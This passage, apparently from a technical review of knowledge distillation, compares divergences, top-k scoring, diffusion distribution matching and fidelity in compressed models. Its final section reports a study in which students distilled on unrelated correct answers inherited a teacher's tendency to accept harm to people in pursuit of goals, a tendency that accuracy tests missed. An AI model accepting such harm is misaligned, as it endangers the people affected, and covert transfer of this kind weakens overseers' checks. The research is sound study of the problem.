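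To find which tokens mattered, the team then gave +1 only to tokens to which the teacher assigned more than 2.2 times the student's probability, and zero to all others. These were less than 1.5% of the tokens, yet the student reached 64.5%. When the team also gave +1 to all the tokens on which the models roughly agreed, the student reached 64.3%. The team concluded that the student can diverge from the teacher on those tokens without much harm.

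That conclusion doesn't follow, because adding the same constant to every token's reward leaves the average update unchanged: ∇ln *q* averages to zero under the student's own probabilities. Giving 0 to the tokens the student overrates and +1 to the rest therefore has the same average effect as giving the overrated ones −1 and the rest 0. The tokens in between aren't moving away from the teacher. In the run that gave +1 to every token, the average update was zero, and the student ended at 40.3%, slightly worse than it began. A small minority of tokens still carries most of the useful signal.

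In another test, the team only lowered the probability of overrated tokens in solutions with a correct final answer, and only raised the probability of underrated tokens in incorrect solutions. This is the opposite of what reinforcement learning on correctness would do, but average scores stayed within about a point of those from reverse KL. On-policy contexts thus seem useful whether or not the solution they came from was correct.

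### Length, learning rate and the amount of data

Other training settings can have a larger effect than the direction of KL. Zhao and colleagues kept reverse KL and on-policy contexts but began with short responses, lengthening them only while the student's entropy stayed above a threshold. Average accuracy was 40.0% with the smaller teacher and 40.2% with the larger one, up from 36.4% and 36.6% when they trained on 4,096 tokens throughout. Average answer length fell from almost 8,200 tokens to about 2,700. The 3.6-point gain in accuracy is three times what they got by switching from forward to reverse KL in long training.

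They also tried a weighted sum of the two KLs on long on-policy responses. Giving forward KL more weight kept most of reverse KL's accuracy without the excessive length, but equal weights still produced overlong answers.

Which divergence performs best can depend on the learning rate. In self-distillation on school maths problems, Zucchet and Linderman found that at a learning rate of 0.00001, reverse KL left the student worse than before training, while losses closer to forward KL gave better results as the rate rose to 0.00003. A comparison at one learning rate may therefore favour a loss only because that rate suits it.

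The prompt format also matters. Before any training, the 0.6-billion-parameter base model solved 42.9% of MATH500 problems when Zucchet and Linderman posed them as plain text, but only 14.9% when they used the teacher's chat format. They therefore used plain text for both models.

*KDFP* trains a student on fixed web text, combining generalised Jensen-Shannon with losses that match the two models' internal activations. After training on 100 million tokens, a student with 1.4 billion parameters averaged 43.6% over nine benchmarks, compared with 42.3% for a simpler method using forward KL and 42.4% for the student before training. The activation losses may explain the lead, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence.

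With the method fixed, five times as much data lowered the average to 42.6%, and a larger teacher lowered it to 43.0%. The extra data erased about three-quarters of the lead over forward KL, and the larger teacher erased a little under half. Anyone copying the method will also need to check its mixture, because the text describes it as 75% teacher and 25% student, but the printed formula gives the reverse at the stated weight of 0.25.

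### Scoring only the top tokens

When developers save computation by scoring only *k* tokens in each context, what the student learns depends on whether they rescale the *k* probabilities to sum to one or group the remaining probability into a single leftover bucket. It also depends on whether the teacher or the student picks the *k* tokens.

Let *P* and *Q* be the total probabilities that the teacher and student give to the kept tokens. Under forward KL, the derivatives with respect to a token's logit are:

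| Method | Kept token | Any other token |
|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | $q_j - p_j$ | $q_j - p_j$ |
| Rescaling | $q_j/Q - p_j/P$ | 0 |
| Leftover bucket | $q_j - p_j$ | $q_j\,(P-Q)/(1-Q)$ |

Rescaling the probabilities of the *k* kept tokens to sum to 1 removes information about how much total probability those tokens should have. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the student gives them (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), and training keeps the first two. After rescaling, both models give (0.667, 0.333), so the loss is zero even though the student gives the third token four times the probability the teacher does. With *k* = 1, the rescaled loss is always zero, so the student learns nothing.

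The bucket corrects the total probability the student puts outside the list, but not how the student divides it among tokens. If the teacher puts 10% on one token outside the list and the student spreads 10% evenly over 1,000 such tokens, the loss with the bucket can be zero even though the student's entropy is 0.69 nats higher than the teacher's.

When the student chooses which tokens the loss keeps, forward KL also loses much of its ability to restore tokens the student has dropped. Suppose the omitted tokens hold 11% of the teacher's probability and 1% of the student's, and one of them has probability 10% under the teacher and one in a million under the student. The full loss pushes that token's logit up with a gradient of size 0.1. The gradient shrinks to 0.00001 if the omitted tokens are merged into one bucket, and to zero if they are discarded and the kept probabilities are rescaled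 to sum to 1.

In Zucchet and Linderman's toy model, when the student picked the tokens, a smaller *k* raised entropy with the bucket but made little difference early in training with rescaling. When the teacher picked them, a smaller *k* raised entropy early in training with rescaling but made little difference with the bucket. One would expect this from a student that starts with its probability spread widely, because rescaling does not train it to move that probability onto the teacher's list.

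They saw the same pattern in self-distillation with a 7-billion-parameter model, where the student picked the tokens. Using fewer tokens with a bucket raised entropy, which helped prevent collapse. Truncation can therefore partly counteract the divergence's effect. It did not affect the experiments that tested each KL direction with each source of contexts, because both research groups computed KL over the full vocabulary.

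## When only the overall distribution of outputs is matched

The losses discussed so far compare the student with the teacher separately in each context. Some methods, mainly for generating images, instead match the student's overall distribution of outputs to the teacher's. These overall distributions can match perfectly even if the two models disagree on every input.

In an extreme version of the earlier yes-or-no example, the teacher always answers A to one of two equally common questions and B to the other, and the student does the reverse. Every f-divergence between their pooled outputs is again zero, even though the two models never give the same answer to either question. The average of the per-question divergences reaches its maximum, which is infinite for KL in either direction, ln 2 for Jensen-Shannon and 1 for total variation.

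If *n* equally common questions each have a different answer, a student can assign the answers to the questions in *n*! ways, all with zero pooled divergence. A student that picked one of them at random would agree with the teacher on one question on average, regardless of *n*.

Comparing question-answer pairs instead of answers alone solves the problem, because the divergence between the distributions of pairs equals the average per-question divergence. But this requires knowing which question produced each answer and having the teacher's answer to the same question.

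### Where training uses pooled outputs

In *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017), Zhu, Park and colleagues trained a network to turn photographs into Monet paintings. The photographs had no matching Monet paintings, so the loss used a discriminator, a second network that learned to distinguish the outputs from real Monets. They pointed out that infinitely many mappings produce the same distribution of paintings, so this loss can't ensure that a photograph of a harbour becomes a painting of that harbour.

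They therefore trained another network to turn paintings back into photographs and penalised any difference between the original image and the image after the round trip. This penalty discourages turning every photograph into the same painting, but it is still zero if the first network swaps two scenes and the second swaps them back.

Diffusion models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it over tens or hundreds of steps. Distillation can speed this up by training a student to generate an image in one step. With a deterministic sampler, the teacher always turns the same starting noise into the same image, so the student can learn to reproduce this mapping, or it can learn to match only the teacher's overall distribution of images. *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching* (Xu, Nie and Vahdat, 2025) reports that matching the distribution often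 works better in practice because the mapping is hard to learn.

An f-divergence between these models is informative only when it compares the distributions of images they produce over all noise samples. For a single noise sample, each model produces one image, so the total variation is 1 and the KL is infinite unless the two images are identical in every pixel.

Text-to-image methods match the distribution of outputs separately for each prompt, pooled over the noise, because the teacher's predictions depend on the prompt. A perfectly matched student could therefore swap which noise inputs produce two of the teacher's cat pictures, but it couldn't draw a dog when asked for a cat.

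### Distribution Matching Distillation

Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2023), in *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation*, trained one-step students with a form of reverse KL:

$$L = \int w(t)\,\mathrm{KL}(q_t \parallel p_t)\,dt$$

Here *p*ₜ and *q*ₜ are the distributions of the teacher's and student's images after adding random noise of level *t*, and *w*(*t*) is a weight. Without the added noise, the two distributions might not overlap, which would make reverse KL infinite. By the data-processing inequality, adding noise can't raise the divergence, so a small loss is a weaker guarantee than an equally small KL between the distributions of clean images. A loss of zero still means the clean distributions are identical.

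Nobody can compute the probability densities of these images directly, but the gradient needs only their scores. A score is the direction in which changing an image would raise its log-density fastest, and a diffusion model provides an estimate of it. If the student *G* turns noise *z* into an image, and *x* is that image with noise added, then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(q_t \parallel p_t) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\big(\nabla_x \ln p_t(x) - \nabla_x \ln q_t(x)\big)\,\frac{\partial G_\theta(z)}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

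One update has four steps:

1. The student generates an image from random noise, and the software adds a random amount of fresh noise to it.
2. A frozen copy of the teacher estimates the teacher's score for the noisy image.
3. A second diffusion model, which keeps training on the student's images, estimates the student's score.
4. The optimiser adjusts the student so that its image moves in the direction of the teacher's score minus the student's.

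The teacher's score pulls images towards the nearest peak of the teacher's distribution, and subtracting the student's score spreads them out. None of these steps uses the image the teacher would have made from the same starting noise.

The original method did use such images in a separate regression loss, which penalised differences between the student's and teacher's images for a stored set of noise samples. Yin and colleagues added this loss to prevent the student from dropping some kinds of image. They tested the method on ImageNet-64, a benchmark of small photographs, using FID, which measures how much the features of a large set of generated images differ from those of real ones (lower is better). The combined method scored 2.62, compared with 5.61 without the regression loss and 9.21 without distribution matching. FID is also a pooled measure, so it can't detect swapped images either.

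The same group removed the regression loss in *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis* (Yin, Gharbi and colleagues, 2024). They argued that it tied the student to the teacher's sampling paths, which conflicted with matching only the distribution. The loss also required paired images. Generating these for SDXL, a large text-to-image model, would have taken about 700 days on one A100 processor, over four times as much computation as their whole training run.

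Removing the loss made training unstable, because the second diffusion model couldn't keep up with the changing student. Updating that model five times for each update of the student solved this:

| Training on ImageNet-64 | FID |
|---|---|
| Distribution matching with regression | 2.62 |
| Distribution matching alone | 3.48 |
| Distribution matching with more frequent updates of the second model | 2.61 |
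| The same, plus a discriminator trained on real images | 1.51 |

The student in the last row scored better than its teacher did with a deterministic sampler (2.32). This was possible because the student also learned from real images, through the discriminator.

Training text-to-image students departs further from pure matching. Developers usually apply guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the prompt by a factor α, to the teacher but not to the model that tracks the student. *Decoupled DMD* (2025) splits the resulting update into the original matching term and a guidance term, which is (α − 1) times the difference between the teacher's scores with and without the prompt. The guidance term generally isn't zero even when the student matches the teacher, so training would push a perfect copy away from the teacher's distribution.

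In the paper's experiments, the guidance term alone produced better images than matching alone, but training eventually collapsed. Adding the matching term kept training stable. A constraint on the average and variance of each image's pixel values also prevented collapse, though the images were worse. The success of these text-to-image students is therefore weak evidence that their distributions match their teachers'.

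### Other f-divergences

Xu and colleagues extended the method to other f-divergences and called the result f-distill. (It is unrelated to f-DISTILL, the method that Wen and colleagues developed for text in 2023.) Write *r* for the ratio *p*ₜ/*q*ₜ at a noisy image. The rate at which the divergence changes with the student's density there is *f*(*r*) − *r f*′(*r*). Differentiating this with respect to the image gives −*r f*″(*r*)∇*r*, and ∇*r* is *r* times the difference between the two scores. The gradient is therefore the same as before, except that each image gets a weight of

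$$h(r) = r^2 f''(r)$$

The weights for four divergences are:

| Divergence | $h(r)$ | Teacher's density 100 times lower | Equal densities | Teacher's density 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | $r/(2r+2)$ | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.495 |
| Squared Hellinger | $\tfrac14\sqrt r$ | 0.025 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Forward KL | $r$ | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |

Total variation isn't covered, because its *f* has a corner at *r* = 1.

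Except for reverse KL, these divergences give little weight to images that are improbable under the teacher. Xu and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the teacher's score estimates are least reliable there. Forward KL has the most variable weights, which makes training noisier. It still averages over the student's images, so it can't easily restore a kind of image that the student has stopped producing.

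The method estimates *r* with a discriminator trained to distinguish the student's images from real ones, which stand in for samples from the teacher's distribution. If the discriminator gives an image a probability *D* of being real, the estimated ratio is *D*/(1 − *D*).

The table shows the FID scores of one-step students on two sets of small images and on COCO, a set of captioned photographs:

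| Divergence | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-64 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 2.13 | 1.27 | 8.17 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 2.00 | 1.16 | 7.42 |
| Forward KL | 1.92 | 1.21 | 8.70 |

The forward-KL result for COCO comes from a separate test of training stability, in which Jensen-Shannon scored 7.45. Forward KL did best on the simplest dataset, but on the other two its noise seems to have outweighed its better coverage.

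Changing the divergence helped less than adding the discriminator's loss on real images. Without that loss, reverse KL scored 4.07 on CIFAR-10 and forward KL scored 3.76. Adding the loss improved reverse KL's score by 1.94 points, and then switching to forward KL improved it by another 0.21. The divergences ranked in the same order with or without the loss.

Reverse KL tends to drop some of the teacher's images, and developers are still working on this problem. Kim, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SDMD*, added a loss based on how far the student's images would have to move to match the teacher's distribution. This increased diversity while still comparing only pooled outputs. *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (2026) instead brings back some pairing. Its student generates an image in several steps, and the first is trained to move towards a partly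 denoised image that the teacher made from the same noise.

### Students that copy the pairings anyway

Students often learn the teacher's pairing of noise and images, although the distribution-matching loss doesn't depend on it. *Why Are DMD Students Lazy?* (Li, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calls this copying and first proves that the loss doesn't require it. If two students have the same output distribution, adding independent noise gives them the same noisy distributions too. The KL at each noise level depends only on those distributions, so both students have the same loss, even if they make different images from the same noise sample.

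In the paper's example, the teacher maps two-dimensional Gaussian noise to the point on a slightly deformed circle that lies in the same direction. The noise is equally likely to point in any direction, so a student that rotates it by half a turn before applying the same map has the same output distribution as the teacher. But for any given noise input, the student's output is on the opposite side of the circle from the teacher's.

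To measure copying, Li and colleagues take the average squared distance between the teacher's output Φ(*z*) and the student's output *G*(*z*) for the same noise. They divide it by the smallest average that any pairing π of the two models' outputs could achieve, then subtract 1:

$$\Delta_E = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z \lVert \Phi(z) - G(z) \rVert^2}{\min_\pi \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi} \lVert x - y \rVert^2} - 1$$

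They call this the pairing inefficiency. It is zero if no other pairing would bring the outputs closer together. For example, suppose the teacher outputs 0 for one noise sample and 10 for another, and the student outputs 1 and 11. The average squared distance is 1, which is the minimum, so the inefficiency is zero. If the student swaps its two outputs, the average rises to 101 and the inefficiency is 100.

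They tested this on low- and high-dimensional datasets, using one-step students and eight-step teachers. On a two-dimensional chessboard pattern placed in four-dimensional space, the student reproduced the pattern but changed the pairings, with an inefficiency of about 8.55. Students also changed the pairings substantially on two other simple datasets, a pair of crescents and a ring of 32 clusters.

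On the MNIST handwritten digits, by contrast, the inefficiency was about 0.037, and most of the student's digits closely resembled those the teacher made from the same noise. Students' outputs also closely resembled their teachers' on ImageNet-64 and on artificial images with no natural content.

The two headline figures aren't quite on the same scale. If the student in the numerical example output 0.1 and 10.1 instead, the same swap would give an inefficiency of 10,000, because a closer match between the distributions shrinks the denominator. Li and colleagues estimate inefficiency from 1,000 samples, and in a high-dimensional space even the best pairing can leave the paired samples far apart, which limits how large the ratio can get. The low MNIST value is still good evidence of copying, but the chessboard student isn't necessarily 230 times worse at copying.

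### Why students copy

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the students still copied their teachers without the original method's regression loss or a discriminator. The regression loss would have been an obvious explanation because it rewards copying directly, and a discriminator might also have encouraged it.

Another possibility is that the teacher had memorised its training images and the student reproduced them. A memorised digit would be much closer to its nearest training image than to its second-nearest. In a check of the teacher's digits, none showed this gap.

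They propose instead that the student can rearrange its outputs only slightly without changing their distribution. In the middle of a uniformly filled square, a student can shuffle nearby points and keep the density even. Near an edge it has less freedom, and a one-step network may be unable to make the complicated changes required.

Two results support this. On MNIST, the student moved closest to the teacher's output, relative to where it started, for digits that were far from most of the training data. This correlation was moderate. Students also copied more when their teachers had trained for longer, which Li and colleagues attribute to the finer structure that such teachers learn:

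| Teacher's training iterations | Pairing inefficiency |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.05 |
| 2,048 | 0.389 |
| 4,096 | 0.237 |
| 8,192 | 0.037 |

However, every student started as a copy of its teacher's weights, so a longer-trained teacher also gave its student different initial weights. Li and colleagues describe their evidence as mainly correlational.

A thought experiment shows that the starting point must matter. Suppose we put a fixed rotation between the noise and a student that starts with the teacher's weights. Rotating Gaussian noise doesn't change its distribution, so training would proceed as before. But the trained student would copy the image that the teacher makes from the rotated noise rather than the original noise. Limited room to rearrange the outputs can explain why a student keeps the pairing it starts with, but not why that pairing is the teacher's. A shared starting point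 isn't enough by itself, though, because the chessboard student also started from its teacher's weights.

Some training setups therefore tend to produce copying, but Li and colleagues haven't tested whether this extends to high-resolution text-to-image models. This matters to designers who preview images with a fast student before generating the final versions with the teacher, as Yin and colleagues suggested for their original method. A developer who wants reliable previews should compare the two models' images from the same noise, because the loss and FID can be low even when those images don't match.

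## Whether close distributions give the same answer on the same input

Comparing the models separately in each context rules out the swapped answers that pooled matching allows. But a low average divergence doesn't guarantee that the student and the teacher give the same answer to a particular question. The average can be low even if they differ completely on a few inputs, and a small difference can reverse which of two nearly tied answers is more likely. Random sampling can produce different answers even from identical distributions. The loss also doesn't constrain the student on inputs that weren't included in training.

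### Four gaps between a low average and the same answer

A forward KL that averages 0.01 nats over a large set of inputs could be zero on 999 of every 1,000 and 10 nats on the other one. If the teacher is certain of its answer to that input, a KL of 10 means the student gives the same answer a probability of about 0.00005. A random test set of 500 inputs has a 61% chance of containing no such inputs. An average of 0.01 means that at most 1% of inputs can have a KL above 1 nat, but it doesn't identify them. Developers can find some of them by looking at the largest values as well as the mean.

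Near ties cause the opposite problem, because the student's top answer can differ from the teacher's even when the divergence is almost zero. If the teacher gives two answers probabilities of (0.501, 0.499) and the student gives them (0.499, 0.501), forward KL is only 0.000008, but the top answer changes. If the teacher gives (0.99, 0.01) and the student gives (0.6, 0.4), forward KL is 0.459, more than 50,000 times as large, and the top answer stays the same. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule out such changes, because it doesn't apply to choosing the most probable answer.

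Sampling alone also causes disagreement. In the three-token example, two independent draws from the teacher differed 54% of the time. Anyone who compares single samples from the student and teacher should therefore also compare pairs of samples from the teacher, to measure how much disagreement comes from sampling.

Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, drew many responses from each model to distinguish real differences between the distributions from sampling noise. They distilled GPT-2 into a smaller version on biomedical questions, using one sampled answer per question. The students' responses varied less than the teacher's, so the distributions did differ. In another experiment, 20 students learned from identical teacher outputs, and their responses varied about as much as the teacher's, so the loss of variety may depend on the setup.

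A student can match its teacher perfectly on every training input and still differ from it on other inputs. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, points out that a distillation loss constrains only the signal it compares, on the inputs it samples. If all the training contexts are maths solutions, two students that answer medical questions in opposite ways can have the same loss. Neural networks generalise, so the student's behaviour on new inputs isn't arbitrary, but a small training loss doesn't bound its divergence from the teacher on those inputs.

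### When the top answer cannot change

For a single input, there is a simple guarantee: the top answer stays the same if the teacher's lead over every rival is more than twice the total variation. To prove it, let *i* be the teacher's top answer and *j* any rival. The student's lead is

$$q_i-q_j = (p_i-p_j) - (p_i-q_i) - (q_j-p_j) \;\ge\; (p_i-p_j) - 2\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$$

Each of the last two brackets in the equality is a gap between the two models' probabilities for one answer. Total variation is the largest such gap over all events, so neither bracket can exceed it. If the teacher's lead is more than twice the total variation, the student's lead must be positive.

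| Teacher | Student | Teacher's lead | Twice the total variation | Guarantee applies | Same top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.501, 0.499) | (0.499, 0.501) | 0.002 | 0.004 | no | no |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.98 | 0.78 | yes | yes |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | A: (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) | 0.30 | 0.40 | no | yes |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | B: (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 0.30 | 0.20 | yes | yes |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as student A shows. The factor of two can't be smaller in general. For example, if the teacher gives two answers probabilities (0.6, 0.4) and the student gives them (0.5, 0.5), the total variation distance is 0.1 and the student's answers are tied.

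By Pinsker's inequality, a KL in either direction below half the square of the lead also guarantees the same answer. No single KL threshold works for every input, because this bound shrinks with the lead, from about 0.48 for a lead of 0.98 to 0.000002 for a lead of 0.002.

Under greedy decoding, the student reproduces the teacher's whole response if, at every position, the total variation between their next-token distributions is less than half the teacher's lead, which is the gap between its two highest probabilities. The same condition applies to distributions over final answers. If the teacher reaches one answer 70% of the time and no other more than 10%, its lead is at least 0.6. A student must then have the same most common answer if the total variation between its distribution of final answers and the teacher's is below 0.3, even if it words its solutions differently.

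Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, proves the condition and extends it to averages. Choose any threshold *h*, and let *F*(*h*) be the share of inputs on which the teacher's lead is below *h*. Then

$$\text{share of changed answers} \;\le\; F(h) + \frac{2\,\overline{\mathrm{TV}}}{h}$$

where the bar denotes the average over inputs. The first term allows every answer with a small lead to change. An answer with a larger lead can change only where total variation is at least *h*/2, and Markov's inequality limits the share of such inputs to the second term. If the lead is below 0.2 on 4% of inputs and total variation averages 0.005, for example, at most 9% of the top answers can change.

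### Decision flips in compressed models

Felicio also measured how often top answers change in practice, using 802 altered copies of 19 open language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Most alterations were forms of compression, such as storing weights or cached activations at lower precision, or deleting weights or whole layers. Some copies had random noise added to their weights.

Felicio ran the original model and the copy on the same text, either the original's own greedy output or natural prose, and compared their next-token distributions at each position. The flip rate is the share of positions where their top tokens differed.

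The flip rate was close to the average total variation. The median ratio between them was 1.05, and for 95% of the copies the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29. At an average total variation of 0.03, roughly 3% of the top tokens changed. The bound in the previous formula allows many more flips, and the median copy had only 16% of the number allowed.

Near ties explain most of the flips. When compression slightly changes the scores of the top two tokens, they swap places only if the gap between them was smaller than the change. At low divergences, these swaps made up a median of 87% of flips. Rounding can also create exact ties. With the usual 16-bit arithmetic, the original models had exact ties at a median of 1.16% of greedy steps, so Felicio recomputed the scores at higher precision before analysing near ties.

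A simplified case shows why the flip rate and total variation can be equal. Suppose only two tokens matter, and let *g* be the log of the ratio of their probabilities, so *g* = 0 is a tie. Compression changes *g* by a small amount *s*, up or down equally often. If values of *g* are spread evenly with density ρ, a flip requires *g* to be below *s* and the change to be downward, which happens at a share ρ*s*/2 of positions. The total variation at a position is *p*(1 − *p*)*s*, where *p* is the top token's probability, and its average is

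$$\rho s \int_0^\infty p(1-p)\,dg \;=\; \rho s \int_{1/2}^{1} dp \;=\; \frac{\rho s}{2}$$

because *dp*/*dg* = *p*(1 − *p*). In real text, large values of *g* are rarer than this assumes, which raises the ratio of flips to total variation. Changes among the other tokens lower it, and the two departures roughly cancel.

### Why KL needs calibration for each corpus

For a given model and collection of text, the flip rate was roughly proportional to the square root of KL, because KL grows with the square of a small change to the scores. The flip rate therefore falls by a smaller proportion than KL does. Training Gemma 3 models to tolerate low-precision weights cut KL to 29–57% of its value under ordinary compression, but cut the flip rate only to 55–77% of its value.

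The constant of proportionality ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across the 54 combinations of model and corpus. An average KL of 0.01 could therefore mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of the top tokens changed.

Most of this variation comes from averaging KL before taking the square root. Suppose one text has a KL of 0.01 at every token, and another has a KL of 0.25 at one token in 25 and zero elsewhere. KL averages 0.01 in both, but its square root averages 0.1 in the first and 0.02 in the second, so we would expect about five times as many flips in the first. School maths solutions resemble the second text, because the original model is nearly certain of most tokens, while ordinary prose is closer to the first. Total variation avoids the problem because it is already proportional to the size of a small change at each token.

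The difference matters when someone compares figures from separate reports. Felicio took pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked how often the copy with more flips had the lower divergence. With the same model and corpus, this happened in 0.2% of pairs for KL and almost never for total variation. Across different models and corpora, it happened in 10.8% of pairs for KL and 1.3% for total variation.

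Felicio then predicted flip rates on school maths problems for 43 pairs of models used in speculative decoding. In 23 pairs the draft model was a compressed copy of the target, and in 20 it was a smaller model from the same family. The table gives the mean relative error:

| Predictor | Compressed copies | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, uncalibrated | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Square root of KL, calibrated on the task | 9.3% | 12.5% |
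| Square root of KL, calibrated on the target's reference corpus | 16.6% | 43.5% |

An error of 4.3% here means predicting, say, 10.4% flips when the true rate is 10%.

Two further tests used criteria that Felicio fixed before collecting the data. On a new set of programming solutions, the ratio of flips to total variation was between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models. Three models outside the original study mostly showed the same pattern, but one had a median ratio of 0.91 on code.

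The study didn't test distillation, and a distilled student may behave differently. Compression changes scores almost like random noise, whereas distillation can make a student systematically more or less confident. Doubling every logit, for instance, makes a model more confident, which increases total variation but causes no flips because the top answers stay the same. A student trained with reverse KL could therefore have fewer flips than its total variation suggests. The results for the smaller models in the table are encouraging because those models weren't compressed copies of their targets, but counting flips directly is still better when developers can run both models.

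A flip rate also doesn't show how much the changed tokens matter. Felicio compared two ways of deleting weights from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Both gave a KL of 0.10 and nearly the same flip rate, but accuracy on school maths fell by 33.3 points with one and rose by 4.8 points with the other.

### Students that had the capacity to match

Stanton and colleagues found in 2021 that students often disagree with their teachers even when the two have the same architecture. They measured fidelity mainly by top-1 agreement, the share of inputs on which both models rank the same answer first.

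Distillation worked as expected on an easy task. A small network trained on 200 handwritten digits was distilled into a student with the same architecture, using up to about 700,000 further images of characters, and the two agreed on over 99% of the test images. But with a larger network, ResNet-56, on photographs in 100 categories (CIFAR-100), agreement stayed below 80% even when synthetic images were added.

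High agreement can also be misleading, because two accurate models agree whenever both are right. Stanton and colleagues therefore also measured how often the teacher agreed with students trained from other, independent teachers. It often agreed with those students nearly as much as with its own.

Limited capacity couldn't be the main cause of the disagreement between student and teacher, since a student with the same architecture as its teacher can match it exactly by having the same weights. More varied training images raised agreement only a little. For students of a five-network ensemble, the best set of image alterations gave 86% agreement, compared with 84.5% for ordinary cropping and flipping at the same temperature.

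The remaining explanation was that optimisation failed to find weights that matched the teacher. With heavily altered images, the student agreed with its teacher on as few as 60% of its training inputs. A smaller network, ResNet-20, reached 79% agreement on its training inputs after 300 passes over the data and only 83% after 5,000.

How often the student agreed with its teacher depended heavily on the student's initial weights. Stanton and colleagues started ResNet-20 students from mixtures of random weights and the trained teacher's weights. When the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mixture, training ended in a poor solution. At 37.5%, agreement was nearly 100%. Starting from the teacher's own initial weights didn't help: test agreement was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from random weights. These results are consistent with those for the one-step image generators that copied their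 teachers' pairings, which started from fully trained teacher weights.

Students can disagree with their teachers even when optimisation succeeds. With ordinary cropping and flipping, ResNet-56 students matched their teachers almost perfectly on the training images but still differed on test images. Adding images improved test agreement but made the training set harder to match. Developers therefore have too few inputs to determine the student's behaviour elsewhere, yet too many for training to match the teacher on all of them.

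### When accuracy is the aim

Disagreeing with the teacher may be harmless if a developer only wants correct answers. A perfect copy repeats all its teacher's mistakes, so a student can be more accurate only where it disagrees. When Stanton and colleagues tested self-distillation on CIFAR-100 with few distillation images, the student was more accurate than its teacher. As they added images, agreement rose and the student's accuracy fell towards the teacher's.

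The relation changed when the teacher was much better than the student. With an ensemble of three networks as the teacher, higher agreement came with slightly higher accuracy. The student with the highest fidelity wasn't always the most accurate, but it was always the best calibrated, meaning that its confidence best matched how often it was right. Fidelity can therefore still matter to a developer who relies on the student's probabilities.

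Tests on language models also support the reply. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) reports experiments that distilled Qwen and Llama models into smaller ones and checked whether the students that improved most were the closest to their teachers. On four of six sets of maths problems, improvement had no significant correlation with how often student and teacher gave the same final answer. On the other two, the correlation was negative (−0.63 and −0.37). There was no significant correlation on eight sets of commonsense questions either.

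They also measured how much the wording of the student's reasoning overlapped with the teacher's, and found no significant correlation with improvement on any of the maths sets. However, the analysis pools students of very different sizes. Distillation improved the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen student by 10.4% on maths but the 7-billion-parameter one by only 0.2%, so differences in size could hide a relation between fidelity and improvement.

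Fidelity and accuracy are more closely linked when there is less training data. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on a full dataset, then distilled them into networks with the same architecture using part or all of it. They compared these students with networks trained on the same data with ordinary labels. On CIFAR-100, distillation raised accuracy from 35.4% to 60.8% when the student saw a tenth of the images, but only from 74.4% to 76.5% when it saw them all.

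Across several datasets and amounts of data, the students whose agreement with the teacher rose most over the label-trained networks also gained the most accuracy. Lanzillotta and colleagues conclude that alignment with the teacher may cause much of the gain, although students improved without reaching 100% agreement. The correlation doesn't establish the cause, because any improvement in accuracy tends to increase agreement with an accurate teacher. A control with students of independent teachers, like the one Stanton and colleagues used, would help separate the effect of alignment from that of higher accuracy.

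These results are compatible. Copying the teacher helps a student that has little data, because the teacher is right on many questions the student would otherwise get wrong. If the student could do almost as well without a teacher, it gains less from copying, and the mistakes it copies matter more. A developer who cares only about accuracy can therefore accept some disagreement, but has to measure accuracy on the inputs the student will receive in use.

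Fidelity matters in its own right when someone relies on earlier tests of the teacher to justify using the student in its place. Software that caches outputs or checks that a new version behaves like the old one may also need exact agreement. Wang accepts that distillation doesn't have to preserve everything, but argues that developers should name the behaviours that matter for the intended use and report any losses. Wang cites a study of distilled code models in which tests with modified inputs found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% that accuracy tests had missed.

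### Behaviour outside the distilled task

Distillation can also transfer behaviour that the developer did not intend to copy. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) used 22 scenarios to train one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid it. Both copies then answered the same science and reasoning questions, which were unrelated to safety. Tang and Yen used only the correct answers to finetune students from other model families and an older Qwen student.

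The students were tested on ManagerBench, in which a model must choose between an operational goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The harm-avoiding teacher avoided the harmful action in 56.3% of scenarios and the harm-accepting teacher in 24.9%. A Qwen2.5-7B student avoided it in 58.7% of scenarios after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 31.0% after learning from the harm-accepting one. The students also improved on unseen questions from the distilled task, and the one with the harm-accepting teacher was slightly more accurate on them, so an accuracy test would not have revealed that it avoided harm less often.

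The two teachers' answers differed very little token by token. Tang and Yen marked each position where the teacher that wrote the answer would have chosen the next token greedily but the other teacher would have chosen a different one. These were only about 2% of positions, and often involved ordinary words or formatting. They then retrained students without using those tokens in the loss, and trained others without an equal number of randomly chosen tokens. The table shows how often the students avoided harm:

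| Student and omitted tokens | Harm-avoiding teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random | 58.1% | 31.0% | 27.1 points |
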